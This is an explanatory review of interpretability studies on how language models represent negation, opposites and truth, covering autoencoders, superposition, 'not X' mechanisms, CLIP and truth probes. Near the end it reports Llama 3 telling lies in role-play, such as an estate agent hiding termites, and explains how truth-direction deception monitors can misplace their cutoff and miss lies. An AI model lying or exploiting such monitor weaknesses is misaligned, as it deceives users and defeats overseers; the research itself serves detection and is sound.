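Reversing the direction w doesn't change the score, so w and its reverse count as one concept. If w is a signed axis from cold to hot, cold soup and hot soup both score 1, and lukewarm soup scores 0. The score shows that the temperature is extreme, but not whether it is hot or cold.

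The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix x xᵀ, which contains the product of every two numbers in the activation, and not x itself. Dooms and colleagues call the assumption behind this the quadratic representation hypothesis:

x xᵀ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …

where each W is a symmetric matrix and most of the z are zero. They adopt it as a working assumption and don't claim to have established it. As with conceptors, x and −x give the same matrix, so the method can't tell an activation from its exact reverse.

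It can still distinguish hot from cold if it combines several squares. In the toy model with a signed axis, let s be the number for the subject and t the position on the scale. Then

((s + t)² − (s − t)²) / 4 = s × t

which is 1 for hot soup, −1 for cold soup and 0 for both lukewarm soup and unrelated text. The sign of t survives because it is measured relative to s, and reversing the whole activation reverses both.

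Dooms and colleagues trained such combined entries on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The entries reconstructed the activations better than single squares did. Some have a positive and a negative side, but the two sides represent alternatives rather than opposites. One entry is positive for "for example" and "for instance" and negative for other uses of "for". Another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing these entries affects the model's output.

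Their results also suggest that counting entries can mislead. When they trained autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, the individual entries agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, but the spaces those entries spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent when the sparsity was similar. A dictionary may therefore have one entry for temperature or two depending on how it was trained, while the part of activation space that varies with temperature stays nearly the same.

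### How unrelated concepts end up opposed

A model itself, rather than the autoencoder, might place two unrelated concepts in opposite directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this in small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions.

Suppose that a network has one number h in which to record whether a text mentions soup and whether it mentions football. Let x₁ be 1 if it mentions soup and x₂ be 1 if it mentions football, and otherwise 0. The network stores

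h = x₁ − x₂

and recovers the two features with ReLU, here with a threshold of zero:

soup = ReLU(h), football = ReLU(−h)

| Text mentions | h | Soup readout | Football readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| football only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The network makes errors only when a text mentions both soup and football. If each subject occurs independently in a fraction p of texts, the network averages 2p² errors per text. A network that used h for soup alone would miss every mention of football and average p errors per text. With p at 1 per cent, sharing h between the two subjects reduces the average from 0.01 to 0.0002 errors per text.

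The ReLU sets negative soup readouts to 0, so the network can use the negative side of the soup direction for something else, such as football. Without the ReLU, the soup readout for a text about football would be −1 instead of 0, and the average error would rise to 2p, which is worse than not storing football at all.

Most of the measurements described so far would classify soup and football as opposites in this network. The cosine between their directions is −1 when both are measured from text that mentions neither. An AbsTopK dictionary would use one entry with two signs, and a bilinear autoencoder that squared h would represent them as one concept. Steering would also suggest that they are opposites, because subtracting the soup direction from neutral text changes h from 0 to −1, and the network then detects football.

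This could also explain why signed entries have opposite effects without having opposite meanings, but Wieciech and colleagues give an explanation that involves only the dictionary. An autoencoder with too few entries will combine features that rarely occur together if their directions are roughly opposed. For two equally common features that never occur together and whose directions have a cosine of c (zero or below), the best shared line fails to capture a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This loss is zero for exact opposites and rises to half for perpendicular features. The audit can't show whether the model or the dictionary put the unrelated concepts on the same line.

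Opposite directions in a model therefore show that it can store two concepts on one line with little loss, usually because it seldom has to represent both at once. Hot and cold meet that condition, since soup is never both, but so do countless unrelated pairs. To show that meaning matters, a study would have to find that antonyms have opposite directions more often than unrelated pairs that occur together equally often. Antonyms share contexts, and a sentence that mentions "hot" may well mention "cold" too, so on grounds of storage alone they should be relatively poor candidates for sharing a line. If they still had opposite directions more often, rare co-occurrence could not be the explanation.

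## What happens inside a model when it reads "not X"?

Even if a model has separate features for "hot" and "cold", it must still process "not hot", which contains the word "hot" but is true of many temperatures. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. Under the *suppression* hypothesis, the model lowers the scores of words related to heat and leaves other words unchanged. Under the *construction* hypothesis, the model represents "not hot" as a whole, and this representation raises the scores of words that fit, such as "cold" or "lukewarm".

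Suppression would make "not hot" resemble the absence of heat, while construction would make it resemble an alternative to heat, possibly its opposite. Suppose a model has to continue "The soup is not hot, it is". The numbers below are made-up *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Next word | Ignoring the "not" | Suppression | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 0 | 3 |
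| lukewarm | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cold | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Either mechanism stops "hot" from being the most probable word. Suppression leaves "cold" and "lukewarm" still equally probable, while construction makes "cold" about 20 (e³) times as probable as "lukewarm". But the output doesn't always reveal the mechanism. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so lowering the logit for "hot" by 3 has the same effect as raising every other word's logit by 3. Researchers therefore need to look at the model's internal activations.

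### Sensitive to "not", but often wrong

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the two hypotheses with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, for 648 prompts, and paired each prompt with a plain version that had "indeed" instead of "not". Each pair had two possible answers, one correct for the negated version (dog) and the other for the plain version (frog). A model was right if it gave the correct answer a higher logit than the other answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

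They tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Plain prompts right | Negated prompts right | Sensitive to "not" | Negated prompts right with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |

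*Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the odds in the right direction, by any amount. A model that favoured "frog" by 100 to 1 after "indeed" and by 2 to 1 after "not" would count as sensitive but still give the wrong answer. The high figures therefore show that "not" usually shifts the odds the right way, but the shift may be too small to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues blame many of the errors on a shortcut in the later layers, where attention makes "frog" a more likely answer because the word is associated with "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contains "not". To test this, they switched off attention from a given layer onwards by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token, which has no content. In Llama, doing this from layer 17 of 32 raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. They picked the layer that worked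 best on these same prompts, so the improvement looks larger than it would on new ones. Even with that advantage, it closes only about 39 per cent of the accuracy gap between negated and plain prompts, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also tested versions of another model, OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then recovered, which suggests that the model learned a bias towards the affirmative answer early on and only partly overcame it. The other models' accuracy of near 50 per cent may therefore reflect a similar bias rather than guessing.

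### From "not" to an answer in Llama

Llama first carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. Zhou and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the negated phrase, reduced them to two dimensions and fitted a straight line to separate the "not" prompts from the "indeed" prompts. By layer 4, the line classified almost all held-out prompts correctly. Any trace of whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed" would be enough to separate them, so this result doesn't show that the model has worked out what the phrase means.

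The activations looked roughly like the representation of the concept plus a shared marker for "not". However, a marker alone can't produce the answer. Write y for the concept's vector, m for the marker and w for the direction that raises the logit of "dog". If the model computed its answer directly from the sum, then

w · (y + m) = w · y + w · m

and the marker would change the logit of "dog" by the same amount in every negated sentence. But "not an amphibian" should make "dog" more probable, while "not a mammal" should make it less probable. A later step therefore has to combine the concept with the marker.

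In Llama, this seems to happen around layer 14. The researchers switched off attention in a few layers at a time, at the position where the model produces its answer. Doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Doing it around layer 17, where they locate the shortcut, raised accuracy, and doing it in much later layers had little effect.

They then used the *logit lens*, as Nadaf did, to find the words whose scores the attention output would raise or lower. This method applies the model's own output step to an earlier vector. The attention output raised "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

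To count such cases, Zhou and colleagues gave another language model, gpt-oss-120b, the ten words that the attention output raised most in each layer from 10 to 18. In more than 80 per cent of the prompts, gpt-oss-120b found at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the denied concept. In more than 30 per cent, it found at least one word related to Y itself among the words that the output lowered most. When Y was Europe, for example, the lowered words included "Europeans" and "european". Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both mechanisms, and that construction is more important.

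Feed-forward blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 then convert this information into answers. Some evidence of how they do this comes from a ready-made sparse autoencoder, in which one dictionary entry at layer 21 raised "Win", "Windows" and ".exe" on a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source.

### What the word lists can show

The comparison between 80 and 30 per cent is weaker evidence for construction than it looks. The annotator saw 90 words per prompt, ten from each of nine layers, and needed only one match. Under the instructions, a match could be an opposite, an incompatible category or anything that strongly implies "not Y", and the worked example accepted "Remaining" as possible evidence for "not biodegradable". The evidence would be stronger with a control in which the annotator compared the same words with an unrelated concept.

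The logit lens may also detect promotion more easily than suppression. It leaves out everything the later layers do, so a signal that causes a later layer to suppress "gas" may not put "gas" among the lowered words. When Zhou and colleagues inspected individual dictionary entries, the raised words were related to the concept, but the lowered words were mostly impossible to interpret. They take this as support for construction, but we would also expect it if the lens were poor at revealing suppression.

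They inspected only about 20 prompts, with about 50 dictionary entries for each, and found 13 interpretable entries across 8 of the prompts. For the other prompts, either the entries made no sense or the effect lay in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The 13 entries show that something like construction can happen, but not how often. The entry that raised "Windows" might also be the model's ordinary entry for Windows, in which case the model represents "not open source" through a typical example.

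The annotator accepted opposites, neutral cases and other alternatives alike, so the 80 per cent doesn't show how often models replace a denied concept with its opposite. For example, "solid" is at the far end from "gas" on the scale of solid, liquid and gas, but "liquid" would be an equally correct answer. If models regularly chose "solid" over "liquid", that would suggest that they treat a denial as stronger than its literal meaning, as people often do.

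### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

A larger study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), gives suppression a bigger role. It uses 105,048 pairs of prompts built from six existing benchmarks of factual questions, reasoning problems and questions about images. Each pair has a plain question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and the same question negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the negated version.

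They tested eight models and considered only the questions that a model had first answered correctly. When these questions were negated, the models often repeated their answers, from 37.4 per cent of the time for Gemma 3 27B to 71.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The two closed models also failed often, with Claude Sonnet 5 repeating its answer in 39.7 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 per cent. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of thing, such as another city.

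A model may process "not" correctly and still fail some of these questions. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so the model might treat the word as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant to ask. The checks on the dataset covered grammar and ambiguity but, by design, not how natural the questions were.

Yoon and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, on questions where the model had successfully changed its answer in response to "not". They swapped parts of the attention output between the plain and negated versions and measured how far the model's preference between "Madrid" and its new answer moved. The direct route from "not" to the final token accounted for at most 1.3 per cent of the full difference. The information mostly travels through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". It reaches those words in layers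 8 to 11, and from there the final token in layers 22 to 25.

At the final token, negation shifts the activation in much the same way whatever the question. The individual shifts had an average cosine of 0.853 with their mean at layer 22. If the shifts are about equally long, this corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.73 between two individual shifts, because

average cosine between pairs ≈ (average cosine with the mean)²

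This suggests a shared marker more than movement along a separate axis for each concept, according to the test for comparing the shifts of different adjectives. The average covers four wordings, so the marker isn't just an effect of the word "not".

The marker also affects the answer. Subtracting the average shift from the final token's activation restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. Subtracting the average once at a fixed layer restored it in 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent without the intervention. The result was similar in Gemma 3 4B but much weaker in the other two models at the layers used for this comparison. The rate rose only from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen 3.5 9B and stayed at about 20 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

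The choice of layer partly explains Llama's weak result. The comparison used layer 24, but a search over all layers found the largest effect at layer 13, close to where Zhou and colleagues found that attention mattered most for negation. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different versions of the model. In a follow-up on factual questions, subtracting the shift at layer 14 moved Llama's preference 21 per cent of the way back to the original answer.

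### How the model avoids "Madrid"

After the marker reaches the final token of the prompt, Yoon and colleagues found three changes in Gemma 3 12B:

- Some attention heads that help retrieve the original answer attend less to "Spain" or its equivalent. In successful cases, one head's attention to such words fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent.
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which supports cities in general and no particular city.
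- A small group of neurons in the feed-forward blocks favours particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

When the researchers restored five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had on the plain question, the original answer came back in 56.3 per cent of cases. The model's preference moved 35.2 per cent of the way back, compared with 2.2 per cent when they restored random components. The five heads and 256 neurons account for a substantial part of the effect, but much of it remains unexplained.

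The third change works largely by suppression, although it looks like construction. When the researchers doubled the change in the 256 neurons, the log-probability fell by 8.26 for the original answer and by 1.06 for the alternative. The neurons had made the alternative more probable only relative to the original answer.

The neurons also favour nearly the same answers whatever the question excludes. For a given kind of answer, negation moved the part of the activation that encodes the model's choice in a similar direction even when the original answers differed. This direction favoured the answer that the model gave most often to negated questions. If that answer is Paris, it is correct when the question asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when it asks for one that is not the capital of France. When questions were negated, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2 per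 cent of cases if the original answer wasn't its most frequent answer to negated questions, and in 34.2 per cent if it was.

Training can make this problem worse. When Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of alternative answers, the first figure rose to 94.8 per cent and the second fell to 18.8 per cent. The model had become better at giving its most likely answers, but not at identifying which answers to exclude. Their own training method instead amplifies the model's existing response to negation, and does so more strongly when the model was more confident in its original answer. This method raised the two figures to 67.1 and 40.2 per cent.

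The same changes occurred when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but they were weaker. The head whose attention fell to 8.6 per cent in successful cases had its attention fall only to 17.2 per cent in failures. Strengthening the changes in heads and neurons corrected some failures, but the model still repeated its answer in 57.6 per cent of them.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that suppression fails when the original answer has too much support. In line with this, models repeated answers more often when they had been more confident in them. But in all four models, the researchers didn't find that the heads that retrieve the original answer gave it more support when suppression failed than when it succeeded, so it isn't clear why confidence predicts the failures.

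### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both studies find that information about "not" passes through other words in the prompt, and that the middle layers then make the original answer less likely and alternatives more likely. They differ on how much the favoured alternative depends on what the prompt excludes. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as computing something specific to "not gas", while Yoon and colleagues describe only the suppression as depending on the excluded concept, with the alternative mostly a default.

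The different questions could explain this, but that is an inference because neither team applied its methods to the other's prompts. "Not a gas" leaves two common states of matter, so excluding one nearly determines the answer, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. A model that always answered "Paris" would be wrong only about France, so it would gain little from computing a new alternative for each country.

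The prompts about gases and continents may also not show whether the model is constructing an answer or using a default. "America" fits "not in Asia", but the model might raise "America" whichever continent the prompt excludes. A researcher could check by changing only the excluded continent. If "America" were still among the most strongly raised words for "not in America", the model would be using a default.

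The two kinds of prompt also require different kinds of suppression. "Madrid" doesn't appear in the question about Spain, so the model can avoid it by not retrieving it. "The soup is not hot" contains the word "hot", so the model has to suppress a concept it has already represented. The amphibian prompts are closer to this case. But neither study compares an opposite with a neutral case on the same scale, so neither shows whether a model that reads "not hot" represents "cold", "lukewarm" or just less "hot".

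*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of a smaller model, used 12,000 pairs of sentences and found that the attention heads with the most influence on negation were in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. The study's score is hard to interpret because it counts a failure whenever "not" makes the target word less probable, even when it should, as with "France" after "Paris is not the capital of". Disabling the heads also moved the score in opposite directions on the study's own sentences and on an outside benchmark, where it changed only from 0.762 to 0.755. The study supports a role for the middle layers in negation, but not a particular mechanism.

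### A marker with no later layers

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, converts a caption and an image into one vector each and scores the match by their dot product. No later layers can use a marker for negation, so the caption's vector must already reflect any effect of "not".

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, subtracted CLIP's text vector for "X" from its vector for "not X" for many kinds of object. The shifts had an average cosine of 0.62, so CLIP's text encoder also has a partly shared direction for "not". The direction had some of the right effect, since an image without the object scored higher along it than one with the object about 70 per cent of the time. Yet phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog" ranked images almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across objects. In a search for "no X", an image without the object scored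 higher than one with it only 11.2 per cent of the time.

CLIP has the problem a language model would have if it computed its answer directly from the sum of the concept and the marker. Images of dogs still match the "dog" part of "no dog". The marker also changes a given image's score by the same amount in every search, so it can't lower the scores of only dog images for "no dog" and only cat images for "no cat".

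The shifts aren't identical for every object, and the differences might carry useful information. Alshehri and colleagues split the "not X" vector into the part that lies along "a X" and a remainder. Using only the remainder, they ranked images correctly 68 per cent of the time. As they scaled up the remainder, accuracy with the full vector rose from 12 to about 66 per cent. CLIP therefore encodes some of the meaning of "not X", but too weakly to change the ranking. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, so amplifying it couldn't help. Five fine-tuned versions of CLIP, some trained specifically on negation, ranked images for "no X" correctly less than 20 per cent of the time.

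Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, reported a similar pattern in CLIP for phrases of the form "A not B", where A was an abstract word such as "wisdom" and B a concrete one such as "shoe". The phrase's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the sum of the two word vectors, A + B, but only 0.27 with their difference, A − B. Adding the vector for "not" to the sum raised its similarity to 0.86. The comparison favours the sum, because anything the vectors all share remains in A + B but cancels in A − B. Even so, the result is consistent with a text encoder that adds a marker for negation and leaves the denied concept in place.

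Before averaging, attention multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix that can reverse the vector's sign, and both studies of language models found attention outputs that lower the excluded answer's score. So Hwang and colleagues go too far in arguing that attention can't subtract one token's information from another's because it computes weighted averages.

### What remains of a denied concept

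If a model marks a concept as negated without removing it, the concept should still be detectable after a denial. Several studies have tested a related case by telling a model to avoid a concept. They are based on the "white bear" effect in psychology, in which people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of prompt: those that mention a concept, those that tell the model to suppress it and those in which it does not come up. The measure is how well the concept can be recovered from the model's activations. The result was

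mentioned > suppressed ≫ absent

Telling the model to suppress the concept therefore weakened it somewhat, but left it far more detectable than if it had never been mentioned. The strong form of the white bear effect would require suppression to make the concept stronger than a plain mention does. A few attention heads showed that pattern, but it wasn't consistent overall.

This is the most direct comparison of exclusion with absence, and it shows a large difference between them. However, a prompt that tells the model not to think of a white bear contains the words "white bear", unlike a prompt that never mentions the bear, so some of the difference may come from the words themselves rather than any further processing of the concept. The small difference between mention and suppression is better evidence about the effect of the instruction itself. Similarly, in recordings of people reading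 negated adjectives, researchers could still decode the adjective, but less accurately.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) did find a rebound, but in the words models tend to produce. When a model was told not to mention a concept, distracting text after the instruction could make the forbidden word more likely to return, and distractors related in meaning had the strongest effect. This need not contradict the previous result, since a concept can have more influence on the next word without being easier to detect in the activations.

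The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 26.7 per cent contributed to the rebound, 29.7 per cent to suppression and 43.7 per cent to neither. They describe the circuits behind the rebound as sparse, which is hard to reconcile with more than a quarter of the heads contributing to it. But heads with opposite effects are consistent with competing mechanisms in Llama.

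In a similar experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly the word's concept was present in their activations. In most models, the concept was present above its baseline level even when they were told not to think about the word, though less strongly than when they were told to think about it. This difference shrank or disappeared with some other wordings of the instructions.

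In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept had faded by the final layer. A concept can therefore be active in a model's middle layers but only weakly present where the model produces its next word.

A model may process the instruction "Don't think about deception" differently from the statement "I am not deceiving you." But if a denial also leaves the concept partly active, the developer's deception monitor would probably score "I am not deceiving you" higher than a soup recipe, even when the statement is true. The score would also depend on the layer the monitor uses.

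## Are true and false two ends of one line?

Researchers have tested absence and opposition most directly on truth, because they can easily write thousands of true and false sentences that anyone can check. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are contradictories, so exactly one is true. A model that tracks truth must therefore change the truth value it assigns to a sentence when "not" is added. The first truth probes did not reflect this change.

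In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction. A linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had found the same failure in an earlier classifier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and concluded that it had learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative statements but not elsewhere. It remained unclear whether models have one direction for truth or several narrower ones, such as one for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

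### Truth with and without the "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that there are two directions. They used six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and wrote each statement with and without "not". They then recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B at the last token of each statement, in layer 12 of 32. This gives four groups of statements:

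| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France | Paris is in Italy |
| Negated | Paris is not in Italy | Paris is not in France |

Subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones gives one truth direction per row: t_A for affirmative statements and t_N for negated ones. Their sum and difference give two further directions:

- t_G, the general truth direction, is proportional to t_A + t_N;
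- t_P, the polarity-sensitive direction, is proportional to t_A − t_N.

These follow from the formula that Bürger and colleagues fitted to the activations:

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average for that topic and polarity. True minus false is t_A = 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and t_N = 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so t_G = (t_A + t_N)/4 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/4.

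The product τp is 1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −1 if it would be false. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp = (−1)(−1) = 1, the same as for "Paris is in France". The direction t_P therefore tracks this value, while t_G tracks whether the whole sentence is true.

| Relation | What the activations show | Probe trained on affirmative statements, used on negated ones |
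|---|---|---|
| t_N = −t_A | only whether the claim without "not" is true (t_G is zero) | gets them backwards |
| t_N perpendicular to t_A, equally long | both, equally strongly | can't separate true from false |
| t_N = t_A | only whether the whole sentence is true (t_P is zero) | works |

The formula would fit the four averages for any single topic exactly, because four averages can differ in at most three independent ways. Here these are polarity, truth and their product; μ already accounts for polarity, and t_G and t_P cover the other two. The substantive claim is that the same t_G and t_P work for every topic. Bürger and colleagues tested this by leaving one topic out when estimating the directions, then scoring that topic's statements along them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for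 a perfectly reversed order. AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements along both directions. For negated statements, it was close to 1 along t_G and close to 0 along t_P.

t_G seems too strong to be an accidental combination of simpler properties. Whether a negated sentence is true is an exclusive or of two such properties, and linear probes can sometimes read combinations like this even when they serve no purpose, but an accidental one should be weak. When Bürger and colleagues averaged out everything unrelated to truth, t_G nearly matched the main direction of the remaining variation (a cosine of 0.98), and t_P nearly matched the second (0.97).

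Together, the two main directions, t_G and t_P, explained just over 60 per cent of the truth-related variation. Some of the rest is specific to each topic. After the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics.

### When the "not" takes effect

How an affirmative-only probe treats negated statements depends on which of the two directions is longer. Along t_A, the average gap between true and false negated statements is

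t_A · t_N = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer, the gap is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi measured both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 they accounted for about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers t_G's share was the larger one and t_P's had shrunk. If t_A and t_N are equally long, the cosine between them is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

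The probes behaved as the formula predicts. A probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 it ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time, and it worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a slightly earlier Llama model, which is about where the two directions are equally strong.

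Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mostly capture a sentence's polarity. But these probes separate true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly, which a probe that detected only polarity could not do. The early layers seem to represent whether Paris goes with France before the model has applied the "not". This fits the evidence that attention around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B combines a marker for negation with the denied concept.

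Bürger and colleagues found one kind of affirmative statement that doesn't fit their formula. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate into true and false along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't treat every statement as either affirmative or negated. t_P may instead reflect stored associations, such as the one between Paris and France, and two arbitrary numbers have no such association.

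Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth of equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" becomes linearly readable in much later layers than the truth of simple facts. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions they found. A truth direction found in one layer, with one kind of task and prompt, therefore can't be assumed to transfer to others.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (July 2026), the independent researcher Vicidomini reported the early pattern about halfway through a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. If t_A and t_N are equally long, the cosine implies that t_P carried about 71 per cent of their combined signal.

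In a second test, Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, without labelling which contained "not", and looked for the main difference between true and false statements. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G. The small model may apply "not" later than larger ones, or less completely. But these polarity results come from one model, and Vicidomini chose the layer for the first test by how well it separated affirmative statements, which could favour t_P.

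The same study suggests that even affirmative statements don't all share one truth direction. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for a probe that used the whole activation. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the figures were 0.64 and 0.84. Vicidomini attributes much of this larger gap to truth directions that differ between kinds of fact. This is consistent with the topic-specific signals that Bürger and colleagues found.

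### Methods that assume two opposite ends

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a probe to be consistent under negation. It needs no labels for truth, only pairs consisting of a statement and its denial. Training pushes the probe towards

P(statement is true) + P(denial is true) = 1

A probe along t_P would fail this test because it would assign a statement and its denial nearly the same probability, so the two would add up to nearly 0 or nearly 2 rather than 1. A probe that only detected "not" would pass, so the method first removes that signal by subtracting the statements' average from each statement and the denials' average from each denial.

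For a linear probe θ, the condition becomes

θ · x⁺ = −θ · x⁻

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations for the statement and its denial. The method therefore looks for a signed axis. A second part of the training goal penalises probabilities near one half, which is where a signed axis would put a statement that the model can't judge.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the method on Llama 2 7B and found that it depends on the second part, the penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on statements about cities fell from 99 to 70 per cent. Schouten and Bloem explain that a direction along which activations barely vary satisfies the consistency condition trivially, since all its scores are near zero. The penalty steers the probe away from such directions.

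Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions in which x⁺ + x⁻ is small relative to the overall variation. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point. The method can also find several features at once, and they used it to replicate the finding that truth and polarity share a subspace.

None of these results shows that false is the reverse of true, because the methods assume it. In the formula of Bürger and colleagues, μ is the average of equal numbers of true and false statements, so the two groups are bound to look like opposites when measured from μ. The direction t_G tracks whether the whole sentence is true, and t_P tracks whether the claim without its "not" is true, so they are not separate directions for "true" and "false".

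The position of zero isn't stable either. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on t_G and tested it on topics it had not seen. It made about 200 errors on statements about cities, and every one was a false statement labeled true. t_G separated the true and false city statements perfectly, but the cutoff the classifier had learned from other topics was in the wrong place.

The same thing happened with lies that Llama 3 told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Scores along t_G separated lies from honest replies almost perfectly, but the classifier got about 8 of 104 clear-cut replies wrong, and 6 to 8 of those were lies. The developer's deception monitor could therefore rank replies correctly and still miss lies because its cutoff came from other text.

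### Statements that are neither true nor false

To find out whether language models encode false as the reverse of true, researchers need statements that are neither. The largest test of this kind is *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which covered 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about city locations, medicine uses and word meanings. The statements that were neither true nor false contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." A program made up the names by imitating the letter sequences of real ones, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist.

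They define the three categories by how strongly the model's knowledge supports a statement S. For a threshold ζ above one half:

- S is true for the model if P(S) ≥ ζ;
- S is false for the model if P(not S) ≥ ζ;
- S is neither if both probabilities are below ζ.

True, false and neither can all fit on one line if the probabilities of true and false add up to 1, because the probability of true then determines the category. With a threshold ζ of 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.9 is true, one with 0.1 is false and one with 0.5 is neither. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it uses a single number like this or something more complicated.

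For each model, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three linear probes, each separating one category from the other two. One version used only the statement's last token. Another, called sAwMIL, used every token and learned which ones carry the signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia", so training treated the earlier tokens as examples without the signal. sAwMIL could also abstain when more than one category, or none, was plausible.

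The researchers scored the combined predictions with a correlation that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. When sAwMIL had to classify every statement, it averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.87 on word meanings and 0.79 on medicines. When they trained it on one subject and tested it on another, the averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

A probe based on the difference in means between true and false statements did much worse, even when it could abstain. In Llama 3 8B, it classified most statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence. If true and false were opposite ends of one line with a suitable zero, these statements should score near the middle. The confident scores may mean only that the probe's direction also responds to unusual names. Either way, a confident score from a two-way probe doesn't show that the model represents a statement as true or false.

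We can't tell from the accuracy of the three-way verdicts whether true and false are two ends of one line, because a three-way probe can also succeed when they are, just as a single temperature scale can separate hot, lukewarm and cold soup. The directions of the separate probes might be more informative.

### How opposed are "is-true" and "is-false"?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode true and false "as related rather than polar concepts". They compared the directions of the is-true and is-false probes, which would have a cosine of −1 if true and false were opposite ends of one line. The average cosine was above −1 for both versions of the probe, and further from −1 for sAwMIL, the more accurate version.

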